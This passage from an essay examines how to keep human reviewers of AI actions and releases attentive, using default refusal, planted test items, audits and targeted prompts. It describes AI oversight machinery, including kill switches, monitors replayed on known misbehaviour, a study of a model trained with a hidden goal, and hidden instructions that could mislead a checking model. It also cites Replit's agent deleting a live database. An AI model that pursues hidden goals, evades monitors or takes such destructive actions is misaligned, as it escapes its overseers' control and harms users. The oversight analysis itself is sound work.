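Common standards could stop a company from losing ground to its rivals while it waits, which no internal rule can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, A News reported. Each company would still have to trust the others' figures. OpenAI has published its models' scores on the measure it proposes, but the scores come from its own internal code and outsiders can't verify them, InfoCom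 notes.

### Refusing when nobody answers

When silence counts as refusal, a reviewer who runs out of time doesn't have to confront the applicant. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she had to keep telling the company that its application was incomplete. Congress reversed this in 1962, and a drug now needs the FDA's approval before it can be sold. Economists' complaints about the FDA's caution show the danger of the newer rule, since an official can keep a good drug off the market by setting it aside without refusing it.

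OpenAI's September guidelines would stop a training run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time. Its earlier 30-minute rule for checking alarms covers all training and evaluation with tools for its more capable models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Control Room goes a little further by denying every request for output if the service itself breaks down.

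Stopping by default can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. An institution with the 1% threshold from the earlier example should stop for an alarm that is false 49 times out of 50. But people who have sat through 49 pointless stoppages will want fewer alarms, or will acknowledge them straight away without investigating, to keep the run going. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI hasn't said how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how strong that temptation is.

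Refusal is already the default for permission prompts, because the agent waits until the user answers. The wait bothers the user, so an agent that set the blocked step aside and worked on something else would remove much of the reason to approve hastily.

### Planting bad items

A reviewer who rarely hears about bad approvals has little reason to worry about making them. Airports address this with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

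Suppose 0.5% of items are harmful, and a reviewer expects to lose a = 4 by approving a harmful item, loses c = 2 by refusing an item and spends k = 0.15 in effort to read one. Reading gains them an average of 0.01 per item, which is less than the effort, so they don't read. Now the institution makes one item in 50 a test. It penalizes the reviewer 10 for each test item they approve, and reveals the test as soon as they refuse one, so they avoid the usual loss from refusing. The tests add 0.20 to the average gain from reading, raising it to about 0.21, which is more than the effort. The penalty for approving a test item can be much smaller than the official penalty of 40 for a real mistake because the reviewer is certain to receive it.

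Laboratory evidence suggests that practice with feedback changes how people search, even without penalties. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. Participants then kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

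Detecting threats at a real checkpoint is harder than spotting planted images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives through US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, when screeners there already worked with planted images. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, and knew its weaknesses. Screeners who do well on planted images may therefore still miss threats that look different. They may also come to recognise the images if the library is small.

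Planting dangerous commands works well for agent prompts, because a program can display a command without running it, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. An employer could do this with its own developers every week. The planted commands would have to vary, or developers would learn to catch a request to delete everything while still approving one that sends an ordinary-looking file to the wrong person. The employer should also mix in harmless commands that look odd, so that it notices if developers start refusing anything unusual.

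Planting fake cases is poorly suited to model releases, because releases are rare and a review board would know if the company had never trained the model. Even if the company could plant one fake a year without the board realizing it was a test, a board that caught four out of five over five years could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The people who test models for the board are easier to check. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The teams knew it was an exercise and had no launch date to meet, so the result doesn't show what testers would find in the last week before a release. A company could check this by including such a model among the versions its testers examine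 during a real review.

### Checking approvals afterwards

Auditing past approvals requires nothing extra of the reviewer when they make the decision. If auditors re-examine a random fifth of approvals and recognise every harmful one, the chance of blame in the example rises from 10% to 28%, and *a* rises from 4 to 11.2. With c = 2, the refusal threshold falls from 60% to about 25%. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were an audit of this kind for pollution readings.

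The auditors should look at refusals too. If only bad approvals come to light, a reviewer can hide mistakes by refusing, as the less able officials do in Leaver's model.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its safety claims from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

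Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so they will test the evidence behind a release more than the decision itself. They should still make a careless safety case riskier for whoever signs it, as long as the assessors don't have to please OpenAI to be invited back.

### Judging how people decide

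Audits can reward luck, because a reviewer who approved a reckless project that happened to go well looks better than one who approved a sound project that failed. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on accountability. People thought harder and more self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about how they reached the decision rather than the result.

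Many safety reviewers answer to an audience that doesn't meet the conditions Lerner and Tetlock describe. An adviser who reports to a chief executive a week before a launch knows which answer would be welcome. A panel that had no stake in the launch and examined the reasoning behind every decision would come closer to meeting those conditions.

Judging people by their process isn't always better than judging them by their results. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right. A company may wait years to learn whether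 it should have released a model, and may never learn whether it was right to withhold one, so people can often judge only the process.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for AI agents at banks that includes a check on reviewers. A bank would state how independently its agent works, for example that a person approves every important action. The claim would fail if the approval logs showed people accepting requests by reflex, which gives the bank a reason to care whether its staff read the requests. But it is hard to tell reflex from justified agreement in a log of approvals, and even Utah's second-by-second records couldn't settle the question. Planted requests would make the test much stronger.

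### Asking less often

Sending reviewers only the riskier requests raises the share of bad ones in their queue. The developer from earlier needs nine seconds to read a command and two hours to repair the damage from a harmful one. If one command in 2,000 is harmful, they save time by approving everything unread. Suppose software automatically approves 95% of commands, and the 5% it passes on include 90% of the harmful ones. About one prompt in 110 is then harmful. Reading the 100 prompts left from every 2,000 commands takes 15 minutes and saves about an hour and three-quarters of repair work on average, so the developer has a reason to read them.

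Product makers already use some ways of reducing approval prompts, but these have side effects. Wang, Li and Tian found in April 2026 that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as they happened (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). An "always allow" button reduces the prompts, but it keeps adding to what the agent may do, and nothing later removes those permissions. Confining the agent to a closed environment also reduces the prompts, but it limits what the agent can do. The limits also have to fit the task. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that were too broad.

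The best-targeted option is to interrupt the user only when an action looks risky. Wang and colleagues found no product doing this in April, though Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for many users. They warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may be able to use the same method to mislead the model that checks it. They also argue that software often can't determine what the user would object to, because the user never said.

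Somebody therefore has to review the software's mistakes, and random checks are a poor way to do it. In the example, one harmful command slips through in every 20,000, so an auditor would have to read about 19,000 automatically approved commands to expect to find one. Planting 200 known bad commands would measure the miss rate to within about four percentage points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company tested in a similar way, by replaying episodes in which it already knew a model had misbehaved. Such a test shows whether the monitor would catch old failures again, but OpenAI built the monitor because of new failures that its earlier tests had missed.

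People may also get worse at reviewing when they do less of it. Mitchell and colleagues point to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice for handling a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work. They suggest rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue. Planted requests could also help by giving reviewers regular practice.

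For releases, asking less often means saving the full review for models that differ enough from their predecessors. That frees time for the decisions that matter, as Anthropic hoped when it lengthened the interval between its full rounds of tests. It also makes the quick first screening very important. A developer could release five small upgrades, none of which triggers a review, and end up with a model that would have needed one if released all at once. Comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version, instead of the last release, would prevent this.

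### Measuring whether a remedy worked

A manager who suspects rubber-stamping may set a refusal target, such as 5% of requests. The table shows what this target would reward if 20 of 1,000 requests were bad.

| Reviewer | Requests refused | Bad requests caught, of 20 | Good requests refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one in 20 at random | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
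| Refuses everything | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

Only the random reviewer meets the refusal target exactly, while the careful one falls short. The target also becomes harder to meet when strict reviewing works. If requesters respond to a strict reviewer by sending fewer bad requests, the refusal rate should fall, and the reviewer would have to invent faults to keep it up.

The share of planted bad items a reviewer catches is a better measure than one that depends on how many bad requests happen to arrive. It should be reported with the share of good items the reviewer refuses, since someone who refuses everything catches every planted item. Whoever writes the planted items shouldn't answer to the reviewer's manager, who would look better if the bad ones were easy to catch.

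A company could check its release reviews by having reviewers write down in advance which test results would make them refuse, and how often they expect the released model to exceed its instructions in the first six months. Auditors could later compare the predictions with what happened, and see how often reviewers changed their criteria for refusal after seeing the results. A model that is never released provides no data on how it would have behaved in use, so the company would learn much more about its mistaken approvals than about its mistaken refusals.
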